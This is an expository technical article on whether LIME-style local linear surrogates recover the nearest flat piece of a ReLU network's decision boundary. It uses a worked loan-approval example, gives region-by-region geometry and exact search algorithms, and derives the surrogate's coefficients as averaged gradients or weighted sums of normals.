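# Does a local linear surrogate recover the closest separating hyperplane of a neural network's decision boundary?

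## What a local linear surrogate is and what recovering a hyperplane means

A local linear surrogate is a linear model that approximates a more complicated model near a single input. Suppose a neural network has approved a loan, and an auditor wants to know which of the applicant's details affected the decision. The network's weights, which may number many thousands, don't give a readable answer. So the auditor makes many altered copies of the application, runs the network on each, and fits a linear model to the outputs. That model has one coefficient per feature, and the coefficients serve as the explanation. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the best-known method of this kind, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations).

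Some users interpret the coefficients as describing how the network's output changes when the input changes slightly. Others interpret them as describing the nearest part of the boundary between "approve" and "refuse", including which features define it and how it is oriented. The second interpretation is more useful to someone who wants to know what would have changed the decision, but it is a stronger claim and can be false even when the first is true.

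### Score, label and boundary

A binary classifier assigns each input a label, 0 or 1, usually by computing a continuous score and applying a threshold. The score may be a logit s, which can be any real number, or the corresponding probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which lies between 0 and 1. The label is 1 when s exceeds 0, or equivalently when p exceeds 0.5. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the label changes.

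A linear classifier has the simplest boundary. Let income and debt, both in units of $10,000, describe a loan applicant, and let the logit for approval be

s(x) = 3 · income − 4 · debt − 2.

In general notation this is w·x + b, with w = (3, −4) and b = −2. The boundary is the set of points where w·x + b = 0. It is a straight line with two features and a plane with three, and is called a hyperplane for any number of features. The vector w is the hyperplane's normal vector, which means it is perpendicular to the hyperplane, and here it points towards approval.

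An applicant with income 5 and debt 2 has a logit of 5 and an approval probability of 0.993. The applicant's distance to the hyperplane is |w·x + b| / ||w||, where ||w|| is the length of w. Here ||w|| = √(9 + 16) = 5, so the distance is 1 unit, or $10,000. The shortest path to the hyperplane runs along the normal vector. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey of attacks on neural networks, gives this move as −(w·x + b)w / ||w||², which here means $6,000 less income and $8,000 more debt. The applicant would then have income 4.4, debt 2.8 and a logit of 0.

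To find the closest of several hyperplanes around an input, one measures the distance to each and takes the smallest. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli et al., 2015) does this for linear classifiers with more than two classes, as the first step towards an algorithm that finds small label-changing perturbations of networks. A ReLU network's boundary is made of many flat pieces even with only two classes, and its closest hyperplane is the one that contains the piece nearest to the input. The normal vector of that hyperplane matters because the smallest change that flips the label is orthogonal to the boundary, as *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) states for boundaries in general, though this needs some care at a corner between two flat pieces. In the loan example, the normal vector gives the mix of changes in income and debt that would reverse the decision with the smallest overall change.

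### How LIME fits its surrogate

Ribeiro and colleagues described LIME for text and images. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) point out in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* that the version for tabular data (rows of named features such as income and debt) exists only in the public software. The documentation for LIME's Python package describes the tabular procedure for numerical features as follows.

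1. Sample. The package draws values from a standard normal distribution and rescales them with the means and standard deviations of the training data. The samples spread around the training mean or, if the user asks for it, around the input.
2. Query the model. The classifier returns its class probabilities for every sample.
3. Weight by distance. An exponential kernel gives samples near the input a weight close to 1 and distant samples a weight close to 0.
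4. Fit. The package runs a ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients, after choosing which features to keep.
5. Report. The user gets the coefficients in decreasing order of absolute size.

By default, the package also replaces each continuous feature with an indicator of the quartile it falls in. Each coefficient then describes a range of values rather than a slope, so comparing the coefficients with a normal vector requires turning this option off.

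Behind the procedure stands the objective that Ribeiro and colleagues set out. The explanation of input x is the model g, out of a family G of simple models, that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g).

Here f is the classifier's output, πₓ is the proximity weight, and Ω(g) is a measure of g's complexity. For linear surrogates the loss L is a weighted sum of squared errors over the samples z:

L = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z))², with πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / ν²).

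D is a distance and ν is the kernel width. Ribeiro and colleagues call the kernel width σ, but here σ is the neighbourhood width, which is the standard deviation of the samples around their centre after weighting. In the 2016 paper, Ω limits the model to at most K non-zero coefficients. An exact solution is intractable, so the algorithm picks K features with Lasso, a regression whose penalty drives weak coefficients to zero, and then fits their weights by least squares.

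Ribeiro and colleagues allow f to be either the probability of a class (the score) or "a binary indicator" (the label). The package uses probabilities. ELI5, another Python library with its own version of LIME, instead trains a second classifier as the surrogate, with cross-entropy loss. Labels show only which side of the boundary each sample lies on, so if all the samples fall on one side, a regression on labels gives every feature a coefficient of zero. A regression on probabilities usually still finds a slope in that case, but it is the slope of the score around those samples, and the boundary may be somewhere else.

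### What the objective asks for, and what readers expect

Nothing in the objective mentions a boundary. The requirement that Ribeiro and colleagues impose is local fidelity: the explanation has to match the model's behaviour in the vicinity of the input. They do not promise that the surrogate lines up with the nearest boundary, and a small change to the loan example shows how far apart the two can be. Let debt count only above $22,000, so that the logit becomes

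s(x) = 3 · income − 4 · max(debt, 2.2) − 2.

This network has a single ReLU unit. For the applicant with income 5 and debt 2, the closest hyperplane is still 3 · income − 4 · debt − 2 = 0, at a distance of 1. The boundary's other piece, at income 3.6, is 1.4 units away. But the debt term is constant within $2,000 of the applicant, so a surrogate fitted to the logit there has coefficients (3, 0) and perfect local fidelity. It gives no weight to debt, even though debt has the largest coefficient, in absolute value, in the closest hyperplane.

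In this field, an explanation can pass one reasonable test and fail another. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that any two of three established faithfulness measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order. One measure compares the score changes that the coefficients predict with the actual changes. The other two measure the score when the features that the explanation picks out are kept or deleted. None of the three measures agreement with the nearest boundary, so a good result on any of them does not establish that agreement.

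Readers still expect the nearest boundary, probably largely because of a picture. In the 2016 paper's toy illustration, a curved border separates a blue region from a pink one, a red cross marks the input, and the surrogate is a dashed line beside the border. *LIME*, an April 2016 blog post by one of the method's creators, describes the same drawing in terms of the model's behaviour around the cross and makes no claim about the border. Teaching texts do make claims about the border. *Introduction to Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)*, by Gruber and Kopper, animates a version with a wavy border and a straight purple line, and calls the line "locally very similar to the black box decision boundary".

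The pictures are fair for the case they show, in which the input sits close to the border, the samples fall on both sides of it, and only one nearly straight stretch of border is within reach. Without those conditions, the line need not follow the border. Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, drew the lines that LIME produces, taking the points where the surrogate's output equals 0.5. They trained a random forest on two interleaved crescents of points and explained three of its predictions with LIME's default settings. The three lines had similar slopes, although the borders near the three inputs ran in different directions. At one input, the line sloped upwards where the nearest border suggested a downward slope. Three points in two dimensions are only an illustration, but they show that LIME's line does not always match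 the nearby border as it does in the familiar drawing.

The expectation has persisted because of how the literature describes LIME. Laugel and colleagues describe it as fitting "a linear approximation of the local black-box decision boundary" in the same paper that shows it missing that boundary. In a review, *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Chou, Moreira and colleagues (2021) place LIME's samples in the neighbourhood of a local decision boundary, though LIME does not search for one. Two papers from March 2026 still use similar wording. *Trust Oriented Explainable AI for Fake News Detection* (2026) describes the surrogate as approximating the boundary in the local neighbourhood, and Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, describe it as explaining the local boundary around the input. The survey *Which LIME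 should I trust?* (2025) is more careful, describing LIME only as approximating the model around an instance. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), including Laugel, also take more care in *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers*, stating that LIME "does not explore the decision boundary directly".

### Grades of recovery

A surrogate recovers the closest hyperplane if its coefficients match the hyperplane's normal vector up to a positive scale factor. Scale doesn't matter because multiplying a hyperplane's equation by a nonzero constant leaves the hyperplane unchanged. For example, 6 · income − 8 · debt − 4 = 0 and 3 · income − 4 · debt − 2 = 0 describe the same line. The factor must be positive because a negative one, though it gives the same line, would make the normal vector point towards refusal.

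The surrogate's own scale, meanwhile, depends on what the analyst fits it to. For the original linear loan classifier, a fit to the logit gives (3, −4). A fit to the probability very close to the applicant gives about (0.020, −0.027), because the probability curve is almost flat at 0.993. The settings matter as well. Garreau and von Luxburg proved in an earlier paper, *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), that for a linear model the surrogate's coefficients are proportional to the model's partial derivatives, with factors that depend on the kernel width, the spread of the samples and the edges of the bins. (In that analysis, which uses binned features, the factors can differ from one feature to the next, and this changes the direction too.)

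A surrogate can recover the hyperplane in this sense and still put it in the wrong place. The surrogate with coefficients (0.020, −0.027) has exactly the right direction, so its output falls to 0.5 along a line parallel to the true boundary. But that line is about 15 units from the applicant, while the true boundary is 1 unit away.

Fitted coefficients seldom match a normal vector exactly, so it helps to measure how closely they agree. The strictest measure is the cosine of the angle between the coefficients β and the normal vector n, β·n / (||β|| ||n||), which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposed. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos use the cosine to compare repeated LIME explanations because it ignores the magnitude of the weights. A looser test is whether each feature has the same sign in both vectors. Another is whether the features come in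 the same order of importance, conventionally ranked by absolute value. For example, *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) ranks the second feature first when the weights are 0.1, −0.9, 0.3 and −0.2.

An exact match in direction brings the signs and the ranking with it. A near match does not, and matching signs guarantee very little about direction:

| Normal vector | Surrogate's coefficients | Cosine | Signs | Ranking |
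|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −4) | (0.020, −0.027) | 1.00 | same | same |
| (3, −4) | (3, 0) | 0.60 | second feature missing | reversed |
| (10, 1) | (10, −1) | 0.98 | second feature wrong | same |
| (10, 1) | (1, 10) | 0.20 | same | reversed |

Which grade matters depends on the use. Somebody asking whether more debt helps or hurts needs the correct sign for one coefficient, and a cosine of 0.98 does not guarantee it. Measuring debt in thousands of dollars in the loan example shrinks its coefficient from −4 to −0.4 and makes income the top feature. Such a change of units preserves the signs but can alter the ranking and the cosine. It can even change which hyperplane is closest, because that depends on how distance is measured. A test therefore has to state its units and use the same ones for both vectors.

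In practice, too, a surrogate can do well on one grade of recovery and worse on another. *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) compared LIME's output with the known coefficients of logistic regression models, which are linear in the logit. On HELOC, a credit dataset with 23 features, LIME found on average 91% of the truly most important features. It also scored 91% for finding them with the right sign, so it almost never got the sign wrong for a top feature it had found. It scored 68% for placing them at the right rank. A logistic regression's boundary is a single hyperplane, so the errors in rank came from LIME's sampling, settings and fit, not from the shape of the boundary.

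## How a ReLU network's boundary is made of flat pieces, and how the closest one is found

A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and adds a constant. If the result is positive, the unit is on and outputs it; otherwise the unit is off and outputs 0. Both rules are linear, so the whole network is linear wherever the same units are on, and its decision boundary is made of flat pieces. One can therefore, in principle, compute the closest hyperplane exactly and compare a surrogate's coefficients with it.

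### One linear function for each activation region

The loan network with the debt threshold has one such unit. Written out, its logit is

s(x) = 3 · income − 4 · ReLU(debt − 2.2) − 10.8.

Let m be 1 when the unit is on (debt above $22,000) and 0 when it is off. Then s(x) = 3 · income − 4m · (debt − 2.2) − 10.8. The coefficients on income and debt are (3, −4m), which is (3, −4) with the unit on and (3, 0) with it off.

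Larger networks work the same way. Suppose there are L hidden layers with weight matrices W₁ to W_L and bias vectors b₁ to b_L, and the output layer has weights v and constant c. For each layer, put the units' states on the diagonal of a matrix M, with 1 for a unit that is on and 0 for one that is off. For every input that produces these states, the logit is w·x + b, with

wᵀ = vᵀ M_L W_L ⋯ M₂ W₂ M₁ W₁.

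The constant b is the sum of c and the biases, each multiplied by the matrices that come after it. One backward pass through the network computes w, which is the gradient of the logit, so there is no need to multiply the matrices explicitly.

*Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) derives this closed form for all piecewise-linear activations and uses it in an explanation method called OpenBox. OpenBox explains a prediction by the coefficients of the linear classifier that applies at the input. These coefficients are exact, and two inputs with the same unit states always get the same explanation. But a different linear classifier may apply at the boundary. For the approved applicant with income 5 and debt 2, OpenBox gives the coefficients (3, 0), the same as a surrogate fitted very close to the input.

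The inputs that share a set of unit states form an activation region. Each unit's state is one linear inequality on the input, so a region is a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and no dents. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) shows a network with two inputs and one hidden layer of 20 units that has 91 regions inside a square. Twenty units have about a million combinations of states, but 20 straight lines can cut a plane into at most 211 parts, so most combinations never occur. According to the known bounds summarised in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (Patel and Montúfar, 2025), the maximum number of regions is exponential in the number of layers and inputs, but networks with random weights typically have far fewer.

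A unit in the first layer switches on or off along a hyperplane. A unit in a deeper layer switches along a surface that bends wherever an earlier unit switches, which *Toric geometry of ReLU neural networks* (2025) calls a bent hyperplane. The decision boundary bends for the same reason, because the logit is also a linear function of the last hidden layer.

### Three hyperplanes that are easy to confuse

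Inside one region P, the boundary is the set of points where that region's linear function equals zero:

{x in P : w_P·x + b_P = 0}.

The boundary inside a region is the part of a hyperplane that lies within that region. If the hyperplane misses the region, the region contains no boundary. *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar, 2026) describes the whole decision boundary of a ReLU network as the union of these pieces over all regions. Because the network is continuous, the pieces meet at the regions' edges. In the loan network, the piece on the line income = 3.6 covers debts up to 2.2, and the piece on 3 · income − 4 · debt = 2 covers debts above 2.2. They meet at income 3.6 and debt 2.2.

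A hyperplane near an input can therefore be a place where a hidden unit switches, the zero plane of the linear function that applies at the input, or the plane that contains the closest real piece of the boundary. The table gives all three for the approved applicant and for a refused applicant with income 3 and debt 2.3.

| Hyperplane | What changes across it | Approved applicant (5, 2) | Refused applicant (3, 2.3) |
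|---|---|---|---|
| Switching hyperplane | A hidden unit's state | debt = 2.2, distance 0.2 | debt = 2.2, distance 0.1 |
| Zero plane at the input | The sign of the input's own linear function | income = 3.6, distance 1.4 | 3 · income − 4 · debt = 2, distance 0.44 |
| Closest hyperplane | The label | 3 · income − 4 · debt = 2, distance 1 | Two hyperplanes tie at a corner, distance 0.61 |

Crossing a switching hyperplane changes the coefficients but usually not the label. The zero plane at the input is easier to mistake for the closest piece of the boundary, because its coefficients are the gradient, which anyone with access to the network can compute. For the approved applicant, this plane contains a real piece of the boundary, but a farther one. For the refused applicant, the nearest point on the plane has income 3.264 and debt 1.948. The unit is off there, so a different linear function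 applies and the logit is −1.008. The network still refuses the loan, so that point isn't on the boundary. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021) warn in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* that the gradient at an input can be perpendicular to a plane whose extension isn't part of the boundary.

*Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) proves that if the zero plane is no farther from the input than the edge of the input's region, then the distance to the zero plane is the true distance to the boundary. An applicant with income 3.7 and debt 2 passes this check, being 0.1 from the zero plane and 0.2 from the switching line. The applicant with income 5 fails, since the zero plane is 1.4 away and the region ends after 0.2. The zero plane may still be the right answer when the check fails, but one has to search other regions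 to find out.

### Finding the closest piece

For an input x and a region P, the search starts by projecting x onto the region's zero plane, using w_P and b_P as for a linear classifier. If the projection satisfies the inequalities that define P, it is the nearest point of that region's piece. If it falls outside P but the zero plane crosses the region, the nearest point is on the edge of the piece. A small quadratic program finds this point z by minimising its distance to x subject to the region's inequalities and w_P·z + b_P = 0. The closest piece is the one with the smallest distance over all regions.

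*Just-in-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the perpendicular distance as the distance to the boundary inside the input's region, without requiring the foot of the perpendicular to lie in that region. When the foot lies outside, the perpendicular distance is only a lower bound on the distance to the boundary inside the region. The refused applicant is a counterexample, with a perpendicular distance of 0.44 but a distance of 0.61 to the nearest boundary point in the region.

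The refused applicant's nearest boundary point is the corner at income 3.6 and debt 2.2. Two pieces with normal vectors (3, 0) and (3, −4) meet there and are equally close, so there is no single closest hyperplane for a surrogate to recover. The smallest change that gets the applicant approved is $6,000 more income and $1,000 less debt, a direction that lies between the two normals and matches neither. This corner is the nearest boundary point for a whole wedge of refused applicants, so such inputs aren't rare. The same happens at any corner or edge where the boundary juts out towards nearby inputs.

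*Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis, 2019) introduces GeoCert, an algorithm that finds the closest boundary piece without checking every region. GeoCert keeps a list of the flat sides of the regions found so far, both switching sides and boundary pieces, sorted by distance from the input. At each step it takes the nearest side off the list. If that side is a boundary piece, the search ends. Otherwise, GeoCert adds the sides of the region beyond it to the list.

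For the approved applicant, the list starts with the switching line at 0.2 and the boundary piece at 1.4. GeoCert takes the switching line, searches the region beyond it, and finds the other boundary piece at distance 1. That piece is now first on the list, so GeoCert returns it. No closer piece can exist, because the search has covered everything within that distance. Moving to a neighbouring region takes little computation because, as Jordan and colleagues prove, crossing a side flips exactly one unit for almost all weights. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) uses the same one-unit flips to explore the regions that a network's real inputs can reach, without listing every combination of unit states.

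### Cost against certainty

Finding the exact closest piece is the same problem as certifying how far an input can move before its label changes. This problem is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the network's size unless P = NP. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) proves a version of this result for worst-case changes to an input, building on earlier work by Katz and colleagues. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) shows that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can even approximate the smallest change that alters the label to within a factor of about ln n in every case, where n is the number of units in the network and the size of a change is the sum of its absolute values.

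*Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network outputs zero for some input between 0 and 1, even if the network has only one input and at most four units per layer. The difficulty comes from depth. With a single input, every region is an interval, and *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that two units from each hidden layer are enough to identify it. A network with a fixed number of layers therefore has only polynomially many intervals to check.

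These are worst cases, and exact solvers work on small networks. Jordan and colleagues ran GeoCert and a mixed-integer solver, which represents each unit's state as a 0–1 variable, on networks that tell handwritten 1s from 7s in 784-pixel images. On a network with 70 hidden units, both found an average distance of 1.555. GeoCert took 4.8 seconds per image and the mixed-integer solver took 4.0. A fast method that gives only a lower bound returned 1.289 in 0.01 seconds. On a network with three hidden layers of 20 units and different training, neither exact method finished within five minutes per image.

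*Fast Geometric Projections for Local Robustness Certification* (Fromherz, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that gains speed by leaving some cases undecided. It projects onto whole hyperplanes, without solving any quadratic programs. The method checks whether any boundary lies within a given radius, and returns "unknown" when the foot of a perpendicular keeps the original label. The refused applicant would be such a case at a radius of 0.5. On a digit network with three layers of 20 units, the method took a median of 0.012 seconds, compared with 11 seconds for GeoCert, and returned "unknown" for 4 of 100 images. With 40 units per layer and a two-minute limit, it timed out on 37 images, GeoCert on 73 and the mixed-integer solver on all 100.

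Duan and colleagues' 2025 system splits the input space only where a query requires it, and keeps upper and lower bounds on the network's output throughout. It becomes exact in a region once it has determined whether each relevant ReLU is active or inactive there. The number of splits can still grow exponentially.

For large networks, researchers mostly search for a nearby misclassified point and accept that a nearer one may exist. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes one such method, DeepFool, which replaces the network with its linear approximation at the current point, moves to the nearest zero plane, and repeats until the label changes. From the approved applicant, the first step leads to income 3.6 and debt 2, a point on the boundary 1.4 units away. A slight push across the boundary changes the label, so the search stops there, even though a different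 flat piece is closer to the applicant.

Stronger searches make the same kind of error. In Jordan and colleagues' digit examples, the exact distances were on average 31.6% shorter than those found by the Carlini–Wagner attack, a widely used optimisation method. For one image in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019), a search that minimised a loss stopped at a distance of 0.494, although the boundary had a point at 0.178. Wang and colleagues run several attacks and keep the nearest point that any of them finds, which lowers the risk of missing a closer point but doesn't prove that there isn't one. A point that is too far away may still lie on the right flat piece, so the distance error alone doesn't show how often such searches return the wrong normal vector.

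### What "closest" depends on

All the distances so far are Euclidean, with income and debt in units of $10,000. For other distances, Jordan and colleagues give the general rule: the distance to a hyperplane is |w·x + b| divided by the dual norm of w. If the distance adds up the absolute changes (ℓ₁), the divisor is the largest absolute coefficient. If it counts only the largest change (ℓ∞), the divisor is the sum of the absolute coefficients. For an applicant with income 4.1 and debt 2, the choice decides which piece is closest:

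| Distance | To the piece on income = 3.6 | To the piece on 3 · income − 4 · debt = 2 | Closest normal vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ₁, sum of changes | 0.50 | 0.575 | (3, 0) |
| ℓ₂, Euclidean | 0.50 | 0.46 | (3, −4) |
| ℓ∞, largest change | 0.50 | 0.33 | (3, −4) |

The choice of distance also affects the path to the boundary. Under ℓ₁, the shortest way to reach the sloping piece is to change debt alone. Under ℓ∞, many points may be equally close, and Fromherz and colleagues report more "unknown" results with this distance, partly because their method has to pick one of those points arbitrarily. The Euclidean distance is the only one under which the shortest path to a flat piece always follows its normal vector.

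Units matter for the same reason. If debt is measured in thousands of dollars while income stays in tens of thousands, the approved applicant with income 5 gets a different closest hyperplane. The piece on income = 3.6 is still 1.4 away, but the distance to the sloping piece grows from 1 to 2.44 because each $1,000 of debt now counts as a full unit. Neither scaling is correct in itself. In *c-Eval*, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2019) found no research establishing which distance suits explanations best, and chose the Euclidean one largely because earlier methods and efficient algorithms used it. LIME's package scales its samples by the training data's standard deviations, so measuring distance in those standard deviations is a natural choice for a comparison with LIME.

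Even with a fixed distance measure, a small change in the input can change which piece is closest. An applicant with income 4 and debt 2 is exactly 0.4 from both pieces. At income 4.1 the closest piece has normal vector (3, −4), and at income 3.9 it has normal vector (3, 0). This $2,000 difference in income removes debt from the explanation, although the logit changes by only 0.6. Alexandr and colleagues describe this switching as a general feature of ReLU boundaries, with the nearest point either jumping to another flat piece or moving onto an edge where pieces meet.

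Near-ties also make approximate searches less trustworthy. At income 4.1, the wrong piece is only 9% farther away than the right one, but its normal vector differs by 53 degrees. For an image classifier, *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) reports that ten runs of the same attack on the same image ended at two clearly different changes of similar size. If several pieces are almost equally close, reporting only the closest one leaves out much of what could change the decision.

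### Smooth activations and several classes

With a smooth activation such as tanh, the boundary is generally curved and has no flat pieces. The natural counterpart of the closest hyperplane is the tangent plane at the nearest boundary point, and the gradient at that point is normal to this plane. The gradient at the input can differ from the gradient at the boundary point, for much the same reason as in a ReLU network. The nearest boundary point can still jump as the input moves, for instance when the boundary curves around the input.

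The nearest boundary point is sometimes easier to compute for other networks than for ReLU networks. For two-layer networks with polynomial activations, *Adversarial Training of Two-Layer Polynomial and ReLU Activation Networks via Convex Optimization* (2024) reduces finding the Euclidean distance to the boundary to a convex problem solvable in polynomial time. Alexandr and colleagues instead solve the equations that every candidate for the nearest point must satisfy. A quadratic boundary in n features gives at most 2n candidates in general, including complex-valued ones, which are discarded. But smooth activations do not always make the problem easy. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) extends its hardness results for ReLU networks to common smooth activations, with only six units per layer and some numerical tolerance allowed.

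With more than two classes, each class has its own logit, and the boundary between the predicted class c and a rival c′ lies where their logits are equal. In a given region of a ReLU network, the boundary's normal vector is w_c − w_c′, the difference between the two classes' coefficients there. The closest boundary is found by computing the distance for each rival and taking the smallest. Alexandr and colleagues prove that this distance is the same with or without checking whether a third class scores higher at the point found. If a third class did score higher there, c would have tied with it at a closer point along the way. The closest hyperplane therefore separates c from one particular rival. For an image classified as a 7, its coefficients might separate 7 from 1 but give little information about what separates 7 from 9.

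## What the surrogate's regression computes

With Gaussian samples around the input, the surrogate's coefficients exactly equal the gradient of the network's output, averaged over the neighbourhood. If the analyst fits the surrogate to labels instead of scores, this average becomes a weighted sum of the normal vectors of the boundary's pieces. Recovering the closest hyperplane then depends on how much of that sum comes from the closest piece.

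### The coefficients as an average gradient

Suppose the samples a come from a Gaussian distribution centred on the input x, with covariance matrix Σ, and the surrogate is β·a + c. With unlimited samples, least squares minimises

E[(f(a) − β·a − c)²],

where E is the average over the neighbourhood. Setting the derivative with respect to c to zero gives c = E[f(a)] − β·x. Doing the same for β, and substituting this c, gives Σβ = cov(a, f(a)), so

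β = Σ⁻¹ cov(a, f(a)).

If the features are uncorrelated and each has variance σ², each coefficient is the covariance of its feature with the output, divided by σ².

A result known as Stein's lemma turns this covariance into a gradient. The Gaussian density p satisfies ∇p(a) = −Σ⁻¹(a − x) p(a). Integrating by parts moves the derivative from p to f, which gives

β = E[∇f(a)].

Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, prove that a variant of LIME they call Continuous LIME has the same expected output as SmoothGrad, which averages a network's gradient over noisy copies of the input x. This average is the gradient at x of a smoothed network, whose output at each point is the original network's average output around that point. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026)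 uses the smoothed network to extend its results to ReLU networks, whose own gradient jumps between regions.

The theorem assumes continuous features and Gaussian samples centred on the input, with no bins, no penalty and no distance weights. The assumption about weights is easy to relax, because weighting the samples is equivalent to drawing them from a reweighted distribution, as Tan, Tian and Li (2023) show in *GLIME*. If the samples have standard deviation τ around x and weights exp(−‖z − x‖²/ν²), the reweighted distribution is again Gaussian, with

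σ² = τ²ν² / (ν² + 2τ²).

The theorem then holds with this σ. If the samples are centred on the training mean instead, the centre of the reweighted Gaussian lies between the mean and the input, and the coefficients describe the network around that centre.

A ReLU network has one gradient per activation region, so a surrogate fitted to the logit has the coefficients

β = Σ_P Pr(a in P) · w_P,

where the sum runs over the regions and w_P is the gradient in region P. In the loan network with the debt threshold, the gradient changes from (3, 0) to (3, −4) at the threshold. Around the approved applicant, a neighbourhood of width 1 has 42% of its samples above the threshold, so the coefficients are (3, −1.68). At any width, fewer than half the samples lie above the threshold, so the debt coefficient never gets beyond −2, although it is −4 in the closest hyperplane.

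This averaging explains why LIME has trouble identifying which features matter on the input's side of a split, a problem Amoukou and Brunel (2026) describe in *Regional Explanations*. Their example model uses features 1 and 2 when feature 6 is negative, and features 3 and 4 when it is positive. By the formula, if feature 6 is negative at the input, features 3 and 4 each get their slope multiplied by the share of samples on the positive side. Amoukou and Brunel treat this leakage as a flaw, which it is when the goal is to describe the model at the input. But it can help recover the closest hyperplane, because the closest piece of the boundary may lie in another region. In the loan network, debt appears in the explanation only because of this leakage.

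However, the average gradient gives no special weight to the boundary. Wang and colleagues recommend SmoothGrad in place of the closest boundary's normal vector when finding the boundary takes too much computation. Their supporting theorem, for one-layer ReLU networks, bounds the difference between the smoothed network's gradient at the input and its gradient at the closest boundary point. The bound shrinks as σ grows, but both gradients belong to the smoothed network. In a very wide neighbourhood, the loan network's average gradient approaches (3, −2) at both points, so the two gradients are nearly equal but neither matches (3, −4).

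### Labels give a weighted sum of normals

Agarwal and colleagues consider regression outputs and class probabilities, not labels. Their covariance formula still applies to labels, because its proof never uses a gradient. The average-gradient form does not. A label is constant everywhere except at the boundary, so its gradient is zero at almost every sample, while its covariance with the features usually isn't zero. (Stein's lemma needs a function without jumps. The version printed in the paper requires only that the derivatives exist almost everywhere and have a finite average, which would wrongly admit labels.)

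A short derivation from the covariance formula gives the right expression for labels. Let A be the set of inputs with label 1, and let every feature have variance σ². Then

β = (1/σ²) ∫_A (a − x) p(a) da = −∫_A ∇p(a) da.

The divergence theorem converts the integral of a gradient over a region into an integral over the region's surface. The surface of A is the decision boundary, which consists of flat pieces B₁, B₂ and so on. Let n_k be the unit normal of piece B_k, pointing towards label 1. The result is

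β = Σ_k m_k n_k, with m_k = ∫ p(z) dS(z) over the piece B_k.

Each piece contributes its normal vector n_k, weighted by m_k, the Gaussian density integrated over the piece. If the whole neighbourhood moves a tiny distance δ in the direction n_k, a share m_k · δ of all samples crosses the piece. The weight does not depend on the slope of the logit at the boundary.

### One hyperplane

For a linear classifier, the sum has a single term. Let the hyperplane be at distance t from the input, with unit normal n. The Gaussian integrates to 1 in the directions along the hyperplane, which leaves only its density in the perpendicular direction:

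β = n · φ(t/σ) / σ,

where φ is the standard normal density. The direction is exact at every width and every distance, and only the size of the coefficients depends on them. In the original loan example, where debt counts at every level, the approved applicant is 1 unit from the hyperplane. At width 1, the coefficients are (0.145, −0.194). For an applicant 3 units away they are (0.0027, −0.0035), which is the same direction at about a fiftieth of the size.

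Fitting the surrogate to the logit or the probability also gives the exact direction here. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the surrogate's coefficients for a linear function are proportional to the function's weights, and their proof covers any smooth function of a single linear score.

The surrogate can recover the exact direction even when it fits poorly. For labels and a single hyperplane, its R² (the share of the output's variance that it explains) equals φ(t/σ)² divided by the variance of the labels. R² is 0.64 for an input on the boundary, 0.44 at a distance of one width and 0.015 at three widths. A surrogate that fits well can also have the wrong direction, as the narrow logit surrogate does for the network with the debt threshold. R² can also stay almost the same when an explanation changes. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) used census data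 and rounded the ages given to a fixed random forest. LIME's R² barely changed across conditions in which its coefficients moved.

The label surrogate also puts the hyperplane in the wrong place. When the input is one sampling width from the boundary, the surrogate's output reaches 0.5 at 1.41 widths from the input. The share of samples that keep the input's label gives a better estimate of the distance. If the boundary is a single hyperplane, this share is Φ(t/σ), where t is the distance to the boundary, σ is the sampling width, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if 84% of the samples around an approved applicant are also approved, the hyperplane would have to be one width away.

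### Several pieces, and the condition for recovery

With several pieces, each weight is the product of two factors:

m_k = (φ(t_k/σ) / σ) · q_k.

Here t_k is the distance to the hyperplane that contains the piece, and q_k is the share of that hyperplane that the piece covers, counting the parts near the foot of the perpendicular most heavily. A piece therefore has a large weight if its hyperplane is close and the piece covers most of the hyperplane's nearby part.

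The decision boundary of the network with the debt threshold has two pieces. For the approved applicant at width 1, the closer piece has a weight of 0.242 · 0.84 = 0.204 and the unit normal (0.6, −0.8). The piece on income = 3.6 has a weight of 0.150 · 0.58 = 0.087 and the unit normal (1, 0). The weighted sum of the normals is (0.209, −0.163).

At the same width, the choice of output gives three different surrogates:

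| Output used in the fit | Coefficients (income, debt) | Cosine with (3, −4) |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | (3, −1.68) | 0.91 |
| Probability | (0.208, −0.151) | 0.95 |
| Label | (0.209, −0.163) | 0.97 |

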